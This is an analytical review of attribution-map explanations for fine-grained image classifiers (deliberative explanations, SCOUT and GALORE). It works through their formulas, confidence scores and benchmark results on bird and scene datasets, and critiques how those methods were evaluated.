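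Even after this fix, the body's value would be only about 0.001, because a probability map subtracts the evidence that competing classes share. That shared evidence is what a deliberative explanation is meant to show. The body appears on the map only because it favours A and B over C. Logit maps would keep the shared evidence, but multiplying each patch's contributions to the logits of A and B gives 1 on the head, 1 on the body and 0 on the tail. The head therefore ties with the body, even though it favours A over B four to one.

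These invented patches show that a high product doesn't guarantee shared evidence and that the treatment of negative values can determine which region scores highest, but three or four patches can't show how often these errors occur in real photographs.

### Ambiguous parts and conflicting parts

*Deliberative Explanations* (NeurIPS 2019) introduces its idea with a visual illusion that looks like either a country scene or a face. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers found the bird example convincing but not the illusion, because the picture is ambiguous only as a whole, not in its individual regions.

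The objection applies to more than the choice of illustration. A prediction can be doubtful because one part of the picture fits both classes, or because different parts clearly fit different classes. The invented bird is mostly an example of the second kind of doubt. Its head favours A and its tail favours B, while its body contributes nothing to the gap between them. A deliberative explanation for A and B picks the body and ignores the conflicting evidence from the head and tail.

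Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. The body is the right answer if they want to know which part could belong to either species, but a poor one if they want to know which part would settle the choice between them. Hiding the tail would change A's probability far more than hiding the body would.

### Discriminant maps and their reversal

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, address the second kind of question. They want to show a specialist why the classifier chose A rather than a particular alternative, B. A discriminant map is large at locations that support A, do not support B, and raise the classifier's confidence:

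$$D_{ab} = N(p_a)\cdot\big(1-N(p_b)\big)\cdot N(s)$$

The middle factor is the complement of B's map. If the maps were exact outlines of the evidence for each class, multiplying A's map by the complement of B's would leave only the evidence for A that B does not share. Real attribution maps are much blurrier, and for two similar species they overlap so much that the distinguishing details get lost. Wang and Vasconcelos include the confidence map to sharpen the result, since they observe that it is usually much sharper than the class maps.

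Without the confidence map, the discriminant map of A against B is 1 on the head, 0.158 on the body and 0 on the tail. Subtracting the logit maps also highlighted the head. Swapping the classes gives 0 on the head, 0.363 on the body and 1 on the tail. Together, the two maps show the conflict that the deliberative explanation does not show.

*SCOUT* marks the regions that support species A over species B in the user's photograph, then marks the regions that support B over A in a photograph of B. In one example, the highlighted regions show that a Laysan Albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while a Sooty Albatross has a black throat and a black bill. The second photograph can be any picture of species B. Wang and Vasconcelos rely on a finding by Goyal and co-authors that the choice of picture made little difference.

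This arrangement works well for teaching someone how two species differ, but less well for explaining a doubtful prediction, because the second map describes a different bird. To see why B came close in the original photograph, a user would need that photograph's reversed map, which highlights the tail in the invented example.

Wang and Vasconcelos call the two-picture display a *counterfactual explanation*, one that shows what would have to change for the classifier to give the other answer. Goyal and co-authors searched for features in the second picture that would change the prediction from A to B when put into the first. *SCOUT* skips this search, so it runs 50 to more than 1,000 times faster on the two networks Wang and Vasconcelos timed, but it does not test whether exchanging the two highlighted regions would change the prediction.

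### One formula, and more than two classes

GALORE treats all these explanations as special cases of one product. With A as the predicted class and $Q$ as the set of other classes the explanation considers, the general formula is

$$M = u\big(N(p_a)\big)\cdot\prod_{c\in Q} v\big(N(p_c)\big)\cdot w\big(N(s)\big)$$

Each of $u$, $v$ and $w$ can leave a map unchanged or replace it with 1, which removes it from the product. For a discriminant map, $v$ takes the complement of its map. For a deliberative explanation, $Q$ contains both classes of the pair, even if one is the predicted class, and $1-s$ replaces $s$.

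| Explanation | Predicted class | Classes in $Q$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heatmap | map | none | none |
| Self-aware heatmap | map | none | confidence |
| Deliberative | removed | maps of the pair | difficulty |
| Discriminant | map | complement of each alternative | confidence |

"Self-aware" here means only that the classifier comes with a confidence score.

The formula extends to three or more classes. With five candidates, a deliberative explanation can multiply the three class maps in each of the ten possible groups of three. Wang and Vasconcelos suggest this for a region of the cormorant photograph that fits Brandt Cormorant, Fish Crow and Common Raven. A discriminant map against several alternatives includes the complement of each alternative's map as a factor. To explain why a bird is a Scarlet Tanager rather than a Summer Tanager or a Red-headed Woodpecker, GALORE shows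 three photographs, each with the regions that distinguish its species from the other two.

In the invented example, the product for all three species is 0.201 on the body and zero elsewhere. The discriminant map of A against both B and C is 1 on the head and 0.018 on the body. No factor exceeds 1, so adding a class can't raise the product. A group of three therefore tends to score lower than a pair even when its shared evidence is just as clear, so the two shouldn't be ranked together.

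### What multiplication assumes

Multiplying the maps keeps a location bright only if it has a high value in every map, and a single value near zero removes it. Averaging would be a poor way to find evidence that two classes share, because a very high value in one map could make up for a low value in another. Wang and Vasconcelos say that the strictness of multiplication makes the resulting maps sharp enough to pick out details of an object. *Deliberative Explanations* left open whether another way of combining the maps might work better, and GALORE kept multiplication.

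Wang and Vasconcelos also interpret the product of the maps probabilistically. If each map were the probability distribution of a separate random variable, and these variables were independent, the product would be their joint distribution. They acknowledge that this is "not exact" because the attributions for the classes and for the confidence score depend on each other, but they defend the product as an approximation that takes little computation.

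The dependence can be complete. If only A and B have any appreciable probability, their probability maps are mirror images, and rescaling turns this into

$$N(p_b) = 1 - N(p_a)$$

The deliberative product, again without the difficulty map, is then $N(p_a)\big(1-N(p_a)\big)$. It peaks wherever A's rescaled map equals one half, whether or not that location supports both classes. For the bird without species C, A's map is 1, 0.4 and 0, so the product is 0.24 on the body and zero on the head and tail. A patch of sky would also get 0.24, so with only two live classes, the product doesn't distinguish shared evidence from no evidence.

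The discriminant map becomes $N(p_a)^2$, which ranks locations exactly as A's own probability map does. B's map adds no information here, though it can change the ranking when a third class also has non-negligible probability.

### Scores from the classifier and from a second network

*SCOUT* and GALORE use the same three confidence scores:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{certainty}} = 1 + \frac{1}{\log K}\sum_k p_k\log p_k, \qquad s_{\text{easiness}} = 1 - h$$

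The first two scores are self-referential, and for the A/B/C photograph they are 0.592 and 0.249. In the third score, $h$ is the output of a second network, the hardness network. *Deliberative Explanations* uses the complements of the three scores and calls them the hesitancy, entropy and hardness scores.

The second network comes from *Towards Realistic Predictors* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2018), which proposes a classifier that declines pictures it is likely to get wrong. This hardness network receives the same picture as the classifier and outputs a hardness score between 0 and 1. It learns from the classifier's results during training because no dataset labels which pictures are hard for a given classifier, and people can't provide those labels, since a picture that is hard for them may be easy for a network.

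The two networks take turns. First, the hardness network stays fixed while the classifier learns to reduce

$$L_{\text{classifier}} = -\sum_i h_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the *true* class of picture $i$. This is the usual training loss with each picture weighted by its hardness, so hard pictures count for more. Then the classifier stays fixed while the hardness network learns to reduce

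$$L_{\text{hardness}} = -\sum_i \big[p_i\log(1-h_i) + (1-p_i)\log h_i\big]$$

For each picture, this loss is lowest when $h_i = 1-p_i$. As the classifier improves on a hard picture, the picture's hardness falls and it gets less weight in the next round. Wang and Vasconcelos also tried adding the two losses and training both networks at once, but they had trouble getting the training to converge and could not fully explain why.

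Unlike the softmax score, this score uses the true class. If the invented bird belongs to species A, the target for its hardness is 0.408, the same as one minus the largest probability. If it belongs to B, the target is 0.641, even though the classifier's output is the same. The hardness network receives no label for a new picture, but it may have learned which kinds of picture the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

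Wang and Vasconcelos argue that a classifier's own output is a poor guide to difficulty because it can be confidently wrong, most obviously on images altered to fool it. They also tried having the classifier share its convolutional layers with the network that predicts difficulty. On photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene, this reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 classifier from 72.3 to 67.6 per cent. They take the drop as strong evidence against difficulty scores derived from the classifier's own output. The drop suggests that predicting the class and predicting the difficulty need different features, but the experiment doesn't test whether the classifier's largest probability is a bad measure of difficulty.

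A more direct test compared two rules for declining pictures. On the indoor scenes, the same classifier reached 75.0 per cent accuracy when it declined pictures with high hardness scores and 72.9 per cent when it declined those with low softmax scores, with both thresholds set to decline 5 per cent of the training pictures. The advantage shrank as the thresholds became stricter, and when they were set to decline 25 per cent, the softmax rule was slightly ahead, at 83.0 per cent accuracy against 82.6. Since the thresholds came from the training pictures, the two rules may also have declined different shares of the test pictures. The experiment supports using the hardness network to pick out the very hardest pictures, but doesn't show a general advantage.

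More recent work on hardness also warns against relying on one number. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, in which the confidence score suggests medium difficulty but the margin reveals a confusion between deer and frog. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages several estimates, partly because a single estimate may reflect membership of a subgroup of the data rather than hardness. Several of its estimates follow a labelled picture through training, for example by counting how often the classifier gets it right and later gets it wrong. Such a count has no gradient for a new photograph, so a second network would have to learn to predict it before it could be used to produce a heatmap.

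### What a self-referential score can add

The NeurIPS reviewer who disliked the illusion also said that the introduction of *Deliberative Explanations* didn't make clear why the method needs a difficulty score. A short derivation, made for this reference and not taken from Wang and Vasconcelos's papers, shows that a self-referential score adds less than the formulas suggest.

Start with the softmax score. The largest probability is, by definition, the probability of the predicted class, so $s = p_a$. Small changes to the activations leave A in first place, unless two classes are exactly tied, so the gradients of $s$ and $p_a$ are also the same. If both maps use the same layer and the same attribution function, then

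$$N(s) = N(p_a), \qquad N(p_a)\cdot N(s) = N(p_a)^2$$

The self-aware heatmap is the ordinary heatmap with each value squared. Squaring doesn't change the order of non-negative numbers, so the brightest tenth of the picture stays the same. For the bird, values of 1, 0.385 and 0 become 1, 0.148 and 0. The map looks sharper because the middle values are darker, but it contains no new information about where the evidence is. A fixed threshold would select a smaller region, but raising the threshold on the ordinary heatmap would select the same one.

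The difficulty map is the complement of A's map. With gradient times activation, replacing $s$ by $1-s$ reverses the sign of every entry, and rescaling then gives

$$N(1-s) = 1 - N(p_a)$$

For the bird, this is 0 on the head, 0.615 on the body and 1 on the tail. It marks locations with evidence against the predicted class, which aren't necessarily the ones that make the picture hard to classify. The location with the strongest evidence for A gets zero, so it can't appear in any insecurity, whichever pair of classes the explanation considers.

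This can remove an ambiguous region. In the photograph that Wang and Wang used, the bird's head supported both the predicted class (Groove-billed Ani) and Shiny Cowbird. If the head were also the brightest part of the ani's map, the difficulty map would remove it from the insecurity for those two species.

The effect makes more sense for a pair that leaves out the predicted class. The product is then $N(p_b)\,N(p_c)\,\big(1-N(p_a)\big)$, which is large where two runners-up have support and the predicted class does not, and such a region does count against the prediction.

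Using the softmax score for the confidence map makes the discriminant map $N(p_a)^2\big(1-N(p_b)\big)$. This can change how patches rank, sometimes for the worse. Suppose one patch has values of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, while another has 0.5 and 0.2. Without the confidence map, the second patch ranks higher, at 0.40 to 0.36. With it, the first ranks higher, at 0.324 to 0.20, although it supports B three times as strongly. The confidence map has shifted the explanation towards general evidence for A and away from evidence that separates A from B. If A and B are the only classes with non-negligible probability, all three factors are equal and the discriminant map is the cube of A's map.

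The certainty score is a little different. Because the probability gradients of all the classes sum to zero, the gradient of the certainty score simplifies to

$$\nabla s_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{\log K}\sum_k \log p_k\,\nabla p_k$$

Its map is therefore a weighted sum of the classes' probability maps. After rescaling, the three patches have values of 1, 0.318 and 0. Their order is the same as in A's map, but the body is slightly darker. With only two live classes, the sum reduces to a positive multiple of A's map, so everything said about the softmax score also applies here. The sum can rank the patches differently when many classes are live.

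The same reasoning applies to any score that is a smooth function of the probabilities. By the chain rule, the score's gradient is a weighted sum of the class gradients. Using such a score can bring in classes that the explanation would otherwise ignore, but a feature whose gradient is zero for every class still has a gradient of zero for the score.

The shared layer alone does not guarantee these results. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path of altered activations, and a class other than A may have the highest probability at some points on that path. The map of the largest probability may then differ from the map of A. The two maps can also differ, for the same reason, with methods that run the network on altered pictures.

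Grad-CAM uses only the original picture, so the squaring result holds, but setting negative values to zero changes the difficulty map. Any location that is positive in either A's map or the difficulty map is zero in the other. Their product is therefore zero everywhere, and every insecurity that includes the predicted class is blank. GALORE's comparison of attribution functions avoided this problem because it used the easiness score.

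The derivation doesn't apply to the easiness score, because the score's map comes from another network's activations, but the score's value is still related to the classifier's probabilities. Without a label, the hardness network can at best estimate the average probability that the classifier gives to the true class for pictures like this one. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, that average would be $\sum_k p_k^2$, or 0.482 for the bird, which can be computed without a second network. Any further information in the score must come from predictable errors in the classifier's probabilities.

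Two networks can compute the same score from different parts of an image, so their maps can differ even when their scores do not. In GALORE's tests, the easiness score was the only one of the three that improved deliberative explanations, as expected from the derivation. But the easiness score also requires a second network, and Wang and Vasconcelos switched to the softmax score when they compared their method with others, to keep the models the same size. A fairer comparison would replace the hardness network with a second, separately trained classifier and use the map of its largest probability. If that worked as well as the easiness score, the benefit would come from having a second network rather than from a better measure of difficulty.

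## Tests against annotated bird parts and scene objects

An insecurity can't be checked directly, because nobody can list the regions that a network found ambiguous. In *Deliberative Explanations*, Wang and Vasconcelos made a substitute answer key from two image collections in which people had already labelled the parts. A region that pairs two species should cover parts that look alike in both. They later reversed the key for discriminant maps, so that a map of A against B should cover parts that look different. Most of the evidence on whether a confidence map improves these explanations comes from this one test.

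### An answer key made from attributes

The CUB photographs come with 15 labelled points per bird: the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, and both eyes, legs and wings. Each part also has attributes, such as the colour of the throat. For each species, Wang and Vasconcelos treat a part's attributes as a probability distribution. The throat of species A might be white in 90 per cent of cases and black in 10 per cent, for example. They measure how similar part $k$ is in species $a$ and $b$ with

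$$\alpha^k_{a,b} = e^{-\left[\mathrm{KL}(\phi^k_a\,\|\,\phi^k_b)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}(\phi^k_b\,\|\,\phi^k_a)\right]}$$

Here $\phi^k_a$ is the distribution for part $k$ in species $a$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. Two species with identical throat distributions therefore have a similarity of 1. The similarity to species A is 0.92 for a species whose throat is white 80 per cent of the time and 0.03 for one whose throat is white 10 per cent of the time.

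They calculate this for every part and every pair of species, then rank the results. The most similar 20 per cent are the *ambiguous* parts for their pair of species, and in GALORE the other 80 per cent are the *discriminating* parts. The split is uneven because most parts differ between most species. A part just below the cutoff counts as discriminating even though it is almost as similar as one just above it.

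ADE20K has more than 1,000 types of scene and outlines of 150 kinds of object. Wang and Vasconcelos treat the objects as the parts of a scene. An object's only attribute is how often it appears in a given type of scene. Its ambiguity for two scene types is the average of the two frequencies, ignoring frequencies of 0.3 or less. For example, a wall is ambiguous between a bedroom and a living room because nearly all bedrooms and living rooms have walls. The 1 per cent of cases with the highest ambiguity form the answer key.

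Averaging an object's frequency across the two scene types hides differences between them. An object that appears in every picture of one type and in 40 per cent of the other gets 0.7, the same as an object that appears in 70 per cent of both, although the first object is some evidence for one scene over the other. For discriminant maps, *SCOUT* counts an object as discriminating if it sometimes appears in scene A and never in scene B. With only about 16 pictures per scene type, an object that happens to appear in one picture of scene A can meet that condition.

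### Precision, recall and overlap

Bird parts are single points, so the test counts them. For an explanation that pairs species $a$ and $b$, let $J$ be the number of parts inside the region that are ambiguous for that pair. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{J}{\text{all parts inside the region}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{J}{\text{all ambiguous parts for the pair}}$$

Suppose a region on the head contains the beak, crown, forehead and throat, and the ambiguous parts for the pair are the beak, throat and belly. Precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3. Varying the threshold changes the size of the region and produces a precision-recall curve.

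Background doesn't enter either formula, so adding a large piece of sky to a region that covers the head doesn't change its precision or recall. A region that covers the whole photograph has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of the bird's parts that are ambiguous for the pair. Regions placed at random have about that precision on average, whatever their size.

Scene objects in ADE20K have outlines, so the tests use *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area shared by the region and the object divided by the total area they cover. The 2019 test uses the ambiguous object that overlaps most with the region, while GALORE combines all the ambiguous objects for the pair.

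### Two scores that do worse than no score

In 2019, Wang and Vasconcelos compared three difficulty scores on the VGG16 network. They also tested a version with no difficulty map, which multiplies only the two class maps. The table gives the IoU on ADE20K in per cent, averaged over regions covering 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the picture, with the spread over three runs.

| Difficulty map | Average IoU | Spread |
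|---|---|---|
| Hardness network | 23.80 | 0.19 |
| None | 23.33 | 0.82 |
| One minus largest probability | 21.79 | 0.03 |
| Entropy | 20.73 | 0.09 |

Both scores computed from the classifier's own output gave worse results than using no score, by 1.54 and 2.60 points. This fits the derivation in the previous section, where a difficulty map based on these scores can erase regions that the predicted class shares with a competing class.

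The version with the hardness network scored 0.47 points higher than the version with no difficulty map, a little more than half the spread in the latter's results. Wang and Vasconcelos nevertheless conclude that difficulty maps are important for deliberative explanations, because the version without one came last in its group. That group compared attribution functions, and every other version in it used the hardness network. The two softmax-based scores did worse than having no map, but they were in a different comparison.

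Their treatment of another small gain suggests a stricter reading. The same paper introduced a *second-order* attribution function, which adds a term for the curvature of the output to the usual gradient times activation:

$$a_{ij} = \left[\nabla g(F)\right]_{ij}^{\top}F_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,F_{ij}^{\top}\left[H(F)\right]_{ij}F_{ij}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. It raised the ADE20K average from 23.80 to 24.26. One of the NeurIPS reviewers called the improvement rather small and asked whether other results confirmed it. In the published paper, Wang and Vasconcelos say that the second-order function generally does better but that the difference on ADE20K is not significant. The gain was 0.46 points, practically the same as the hardness network's 0.47, and its spread was smaller. If one isn't significant, it is hard to see how the other could be. GALORE did not include the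 second-order function among the five it compared.

The averages also depend heavily on the size of the regions. With the hardness network, IoU rose from 8.63 per cent for regions covering a tenth of the picture to 38.29 per cent for regions covering half. Many of the ambiguous objects are walls, floors and buildings, and a region covering a tenth of the picture can reach an IoU of at most 20 per cent with a wall that covers half the picture. The largest regions therefore dominate the average, and most of the hardness network's gain comes from them. Its lead over using no difficulty map was 0.09 points for regions covering a tenth of the picture and 0.90 points for those covering half, where the spread without the map was 1.59 points.

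### Flat curves on the bird photographs

The results on CUB look stronger. Random insecurities had a precision of about 20 per cent, and all three scores did much better. The hardness network outperformed the other two by a wide margin, and removing its map gave a worse curve.

However, an explanation can beat 20 per cent without finding the right part of the bird. On average across all pairs of species, one part in five is ambiguous, but the five most probable species for a photograph tend to look alike, so they share more than a fifth of their parts. If the random baseline used pairs from all 200 species, some of the improvement came from naming similar species rather than from placing the region well.

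Precision also stayed fairly constant as recall rose. Wang and Vasconcelos think this and the rising IoU on ADE20K suggest that insecurities tend to cover ambiguous regions but with imperfect outlines. But regions scattered at random over the bird would also give constant precision, at a level that depends only on how much the two species share. If the brightest spots were the best guide to ambiguity, precision should start high and fall as the region spreads over the rest of the bird.

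The differences in results between the scores are better evidence, provided that all the scores were tested on the same photographs. Wang and Vasconcelos explained only the 100 test photographs with the highest difficulty, and the main text doesn't make clear whether each score was used to select its own 100. The pairs of species come from the class maps, which don't depend on the score. The hardness network's lead would therefore have to come from better-placed regions if the photographs were the same, but if they differed, it could come from photographs whose most likely species happen to have more parts in common. The same uncertainty applies to the ADE20K table, including the poor results of the softmax-based scores.

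Testing only on hard pictures is reasonable, since a list of competitors is most needed there. But the results may not hold for pictures of ordinary difficulty.

### GALORE's ablation and the derivation

In 2023, Wang and Vasconcelos repeated the comparison of scores for all three kinds of explanation. For discriminant maps, they simulated two kinds of user. A beginner asks about a random alternative class, and an advanced user asks about the class that AlexNet, a smaller and less accurate network, predicted for the picture. The advanced user's alternatives are usually much closer to the classifier's prediction.

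They conclude that confidence is useful for every kind of explanation, but the details differ. The table compares their description of the results with what the derivation implies for the softmax score, which is the largest probability.

| Explanation | Expected effect of the softmax score | GALORE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-aware heatmap | Same ranking of locations | Confidence helped, easiness most |
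| Discriminant map | Ranking can change for better or worse | Confidence helped, more for advanced users |
| Deliberative | Can erase shared evidence for the predicted class | Only easiness beat the baseline |

The deliberative row is consistent with the derivation and repeats the 2019 pattern. Wang and Vasconcelos similarly conclude that self-referential difficulty scores "are not always reliable". The derivation suggests a more specific fault that better calibration wouldn't fix. Even when the largest probability is perfectly reliable, its gradient points along the gradient of the predicted class.

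The discriminant row is also consistent, because the class maps of similar species overlap, so a third map can help more. The easiness score was substantially better than the other two for advanced users, but not for beginners, whose alternatives are easy to tell apart. *SCOUT* had earlier reported that discriminant maps beat ordinary heatmaps whichever confidence score they used. That comparison added both B's map and the confidence map, so it can't show what confidence contributed.

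The result for self-aware heatmaps is puzzling. Wang and Vasconcelos single out deliberative explanations as the case where only the easiness score helped, which seems to imply that the other scores improved ordinary heatmaps. But when the confidence map and the ordinary heatmap come from the same layer, the softmax score just squares the heatmap, so the precision-recall curves with and without the score should be identical. Any gap must come from something outside the formula, such as taking the confidence map from a different layer, which GALORE allows. On ADE20K, comparing the ordinary and squared heatmaps at the same fixed threshold would also produce a gap, because squaring shrinks the region.

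Few parts have attributes found in only one species, so the test counts as correct the parts that separate the predicted species from a few randomly chosen others. An ordinary heatmap that correctly highlights a blue body shared with those species therefore scores lower. A better result on this test means that the map became more contrastive, not necessarily that it shows more accurately what raised the predicted class's score.

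Only the easiness score did well throughout, but the ablation lacks the control suggested earlier, which replaces the hardness network with a second ordinary classifier.

In the remaining ablations, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM (which weights channels using forward passes instead of gradients) and SHAP (which divides credit using Shapley values from game theory) all beat plain gradient times activation. The differences were small, and none of the four was consistently best. An insecurity's strength, the average brightness inside its region, correlated strongly with its precision on CUB. This gives some support for ranking insecurities by strength, but individual rankings can still be wrong, as in the invented bird example, where the wrong pair came first.

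Explanations with three classes had higher precision than those with two at the same recall. Wang and Vasconcelos suggest that a third map reduces the risk of missing a shared attribute. The answer key may also be more lenient for three classes. A part's similarity across three species is the lowest of its three pairwise similarities, so values are generally lower, and so is the cut-off for the top 20 per cent. Three closely related gulls could therefore meet this cut-off on parts that would not meet the cut-off for pairs.

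### The exhaustive patch search

The main rival in these tests comes from Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. Their method looks for the smallest exchange of patches that would change the classifier's answer from A to B. It works as follows:

1. Run the user's photograph and a photograph of species B through the network as far as the last convolutional layer, which gives a grid of cells for each.
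2. Copy one cell from B's grid over one cell of the user's grid.
3. Run the altered grid through the rest of the network and record B's probability.
4. Try every combination of cells and keep the one that raises B's probability most.
5. Repeat with the remaining cells until the classifier answers B.

On a 7 by 7 grid, one round of the search tries 49 × 49, or 2,401, combinations. Changing the answer to a species with similar attributes took an average of 5.3 exchanges, and changing it to a random species took 7.4.

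Goyal and colleagues also measured how much the choice of competitor matters. The best cell to replace in the user's picture stayed the same 78 per cent of the time when they used a different photograph of species B, but only 42 per cent of the time when they changed the species. Naming a different runner-up therefore often changes where the explanation points, whereas a single heatmap for the predicted class doesn't depend on the runner-up.

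*SCOUT* compares the two methods on CUB, using regions one grid cell in size. Each entry below gives the search's result first and *SCOUT*'s second. Part overlap is the number of discriminating parts that both highlighted regions contain, divided by the number that at least one contains.

| Network and user | Precision | Recall | Part overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, beginner | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.15 |
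| VGG16, advanced | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.14 |
| ResNet-50, beginner | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, advanced | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.15 |

*SCOUT* leads on precision in every row, usually by several times the spread between runs. But random picks would also score well on this test. The key counts 80 per cent of all cases as discriminating, so for a random pair of species, a part picked at random should be right about 80 per cent of the time. The beginners' figures of 0.76 and 0.84 are on either side of that. Similar species have fewer discriminating parts, so chance precision must be lower for advanced users, but there is no random baseline to show how far 0.64 is above it.

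The regions are also tiny. On VGG16, a cell covers about half a per cent of the picture. A random pair has roughly 12 discriminating parts, so a recall of 0.05 means that the average region contains 0.6 parts and at least four regions in ten contain none. *SCOUT*'s part overlap rose to as much as 0.5 when regions covered 10 per cent of the picture on VGG16 and 20 per cent on ResNet-50, but the exhaustive search would be too slow to run for comparison at those sizes.

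Wang and Vasconcelos ran this comparison with the softmax score, so the easiness score did not contribute to *SCOUT*'s lead. GALORE also used the softmax score, as its difficulty score, when it compared deliberative explanations with a baseline that Wang and Vasconcelos designed, a patch search adapted to look for features that two classes share. The deliberative explanations did better than the baseline, although this difficulty score had done no better than using no score in GALORE's ablation.

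*SCOUT* is faster than the search, but how much faster depends on the set-up. It processed 26.5 pictures a second on VGG16 and 78.5 on ResNet-50, while the search processed 0.02 and 1.13, so *SCOUT* was about 1,300 and 70 times faster. The VGG16 comparison used a 14 by 14 grid, where one round has 38,416 combinations, 16 times as many as on the 7 by 7 grid that Goyal and colleagues used. They reported 1.34 to 1.85 seconds per picture on VGG16 for the whole series of exchanges, on the same model of graphics card, which would make *SCOUT* 35 to 50 times faster. They also offer a quicker version that replaces the search with gradient steps and finds the same exchange in 80 per cent of cases.

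### An outside comparison with a different result

In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues at Meta (2022) reran both methods while developing a third, which extends the patch search with a preference for exchanging similar cells, so that a wing doesn't replace a head. As the alternative to each species, they used the one the network most often confused it with. They counted how often a highlighted cell lay near any labelled part, and how often the two highlighted cells showed the same part.

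A further test with ResNet-50 on CUB came closer to measuring whether the explanation finds a real difference between the two species. It used the highlighted cells to identify the attribute that mattered most, such as a hooked bill, and checked whether only one of the species has it.

| Test | SCOUT | Patch search | Meta's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a part, VGG16 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 73.5 |
| Near a part, ResNet-50 | 43.0 | 61.4 | 71.7 |
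| Same part, VGG16 | 18.1 | 17.2 | 39.6 |
| Same part, ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 36.1 |
| Distinguishing attribute, ResNet-50 | 46.7 | 67.0 | 74.5 |

The two older methods tie on VGG16, but *SCOUT* is far behind the other on ResNet-50, where Wang and Vasconcelos had found it slightly ahead. The gap on ResNet-50 also appears on a larger bird dataset with 1,486 species (53.9 against 70.5 for cells near a part) and on photographs of dogs (35.3 against 42.7).

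Vandenhende and colleagues were promoting their own method, which builds on the patch search. But it beat both older methods, so they had little to gain from how those two ranked. The measures probably explain part of the disagreement, since a cell near any part counts as a success even if the part is identical in both species. That can't explain the result of the attribute test, where only a distinguishing attribute counts. The advantage *SCOUT* showed on the test in its original paper therefore doesn't seem to carry over to other ways of marking the same photographs.

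Vandenhende and colleagues tested *SCOUT* only as a whole, not with and without a confidence score, so their results don't show what the confidence map contributes. More recent work has the same limitation. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) includes *SCOUT* as a baseline, but only for single exchanges, because the method produces one region per picture and can't be extended to a series. The evidence that confidence scores improve accuracy on annotated parts therefore comes from ablations by the team that designed both the explanations and the reference answers used to score them.

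### Shifted pictures and random weights

Wang and Vasconcelos made two further checks on GALORE that don't depend on how well the key reflects human judgement. In one, they moved each test picture by 1 to 10 pixels in four directions and compared the new regions with the old. The average IoU was almost always above 75 per cent. This is a fairly gentle test, because each cell in VGG16's 14 by 14 grid spans 16 pixels of a standard 224-pixel picture, so even the largest shift is less than one cell. Low thresholds also produce large regions, which overlap heavily whatever the method.

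The other check replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. An explanation that hardly changes cannot be describing what the network has learned, and some heatmap methods fail this way because they trace the edges in a picture. Every attribution function tested was more accurate with the trained weights than with random ones, so the maps do depend on training. The difference was larger for counterfactual than for deliberative explanations. However, a map could pass this check and still misplace the evidence for two similar gulls.

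### Whose ambiguity the annotations record

The annotations describe species rather than individual photographs, so they give every picture of a Glaucous Gull the same ambiguous parts for a given competing species, even if the bird in it is unusually dark. They also cover only the attributes that people thought to record. Wang and Vasconcelos explain one insecurity in the cormorant photograph by the bird's black legs and tail, which two raven species share. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how they knew that the cause wasn't the presence of "two pointy sticks". The annotations can't rule that out, because they show only that the region contains something the species have in common. The test therefore measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

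The difference matters when a network uses something unexpected. Wang and Vasconcelos criticise the patch search because it sometimes highlights irrelevant cues such as the background. But if copying in a patch of background raised the probability of species B more than any other exchange, the background was relevant to the network. A user deciding whether to trust the prediction should see that region, even though the part-based key gives no credit for it.

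A low score is ambiguous for the same reason, since either the map misrepresents the network or the network relies on something that nobody annotated. Wang and Vasconcelos assume the first when they compare confidence scores and the second when they compare networks. On CUB, ResNet-50's insecurities were much more accurate than VGG16's, although the two networks classify about equally well, and they infer that ResNet-50 deliberates in a more human-like way. In the 2019 results for ADE20K, VGG16 scored higher, at 23.80 against 22.60 for ResNet-50. They see no clear difference between the two networks on that dataset, although the gap is more than twice the gain from the hardness network.

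The test also counts only one kind of doubt because of how it defines an ambiguous part. The ground truth for deliberative explanations contains only shared parts, so an explanation that correctly showed a conflict between the head and the tail would score poorly.

The ablations use only convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50), which date from 2012 to 2016. The maps depend on each cell in the network's last grid still corresponding to a place in the image, and this did not hold for the Vision Transformer that Eriksson and colleagues tried. Multiplying three maps would not restore that correspondence, so the gains reported for the easiness score may not hold for transformers.

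## Tests that remove image regions and watch the probabilities

Covering the highlighted part of the image and running the network again is a more direct check than comparing the heatmap with annotated parts. If the network favors species A over species B because of the head, hiding the head should move probability from A to B.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two standard tests in *RISE*. *Deletion* removes pixels from the picture, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and tracks the probability of the explained class:

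$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_a\big(x^{(s)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(s)}$ is the picture without its $s$ top-ranked pixels. A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. *Insertion* starts with a blank or blurred picture and adds the top-ranked pixels first, and a high score is good. $S$ is usually the number of pixels in the picture, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that used only 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent of them. Scores with different stopping points aren't comparable. The same paper trains classifiers to do well on insertion and deletion, so the two scores are no longer an independent check for those classifiers.

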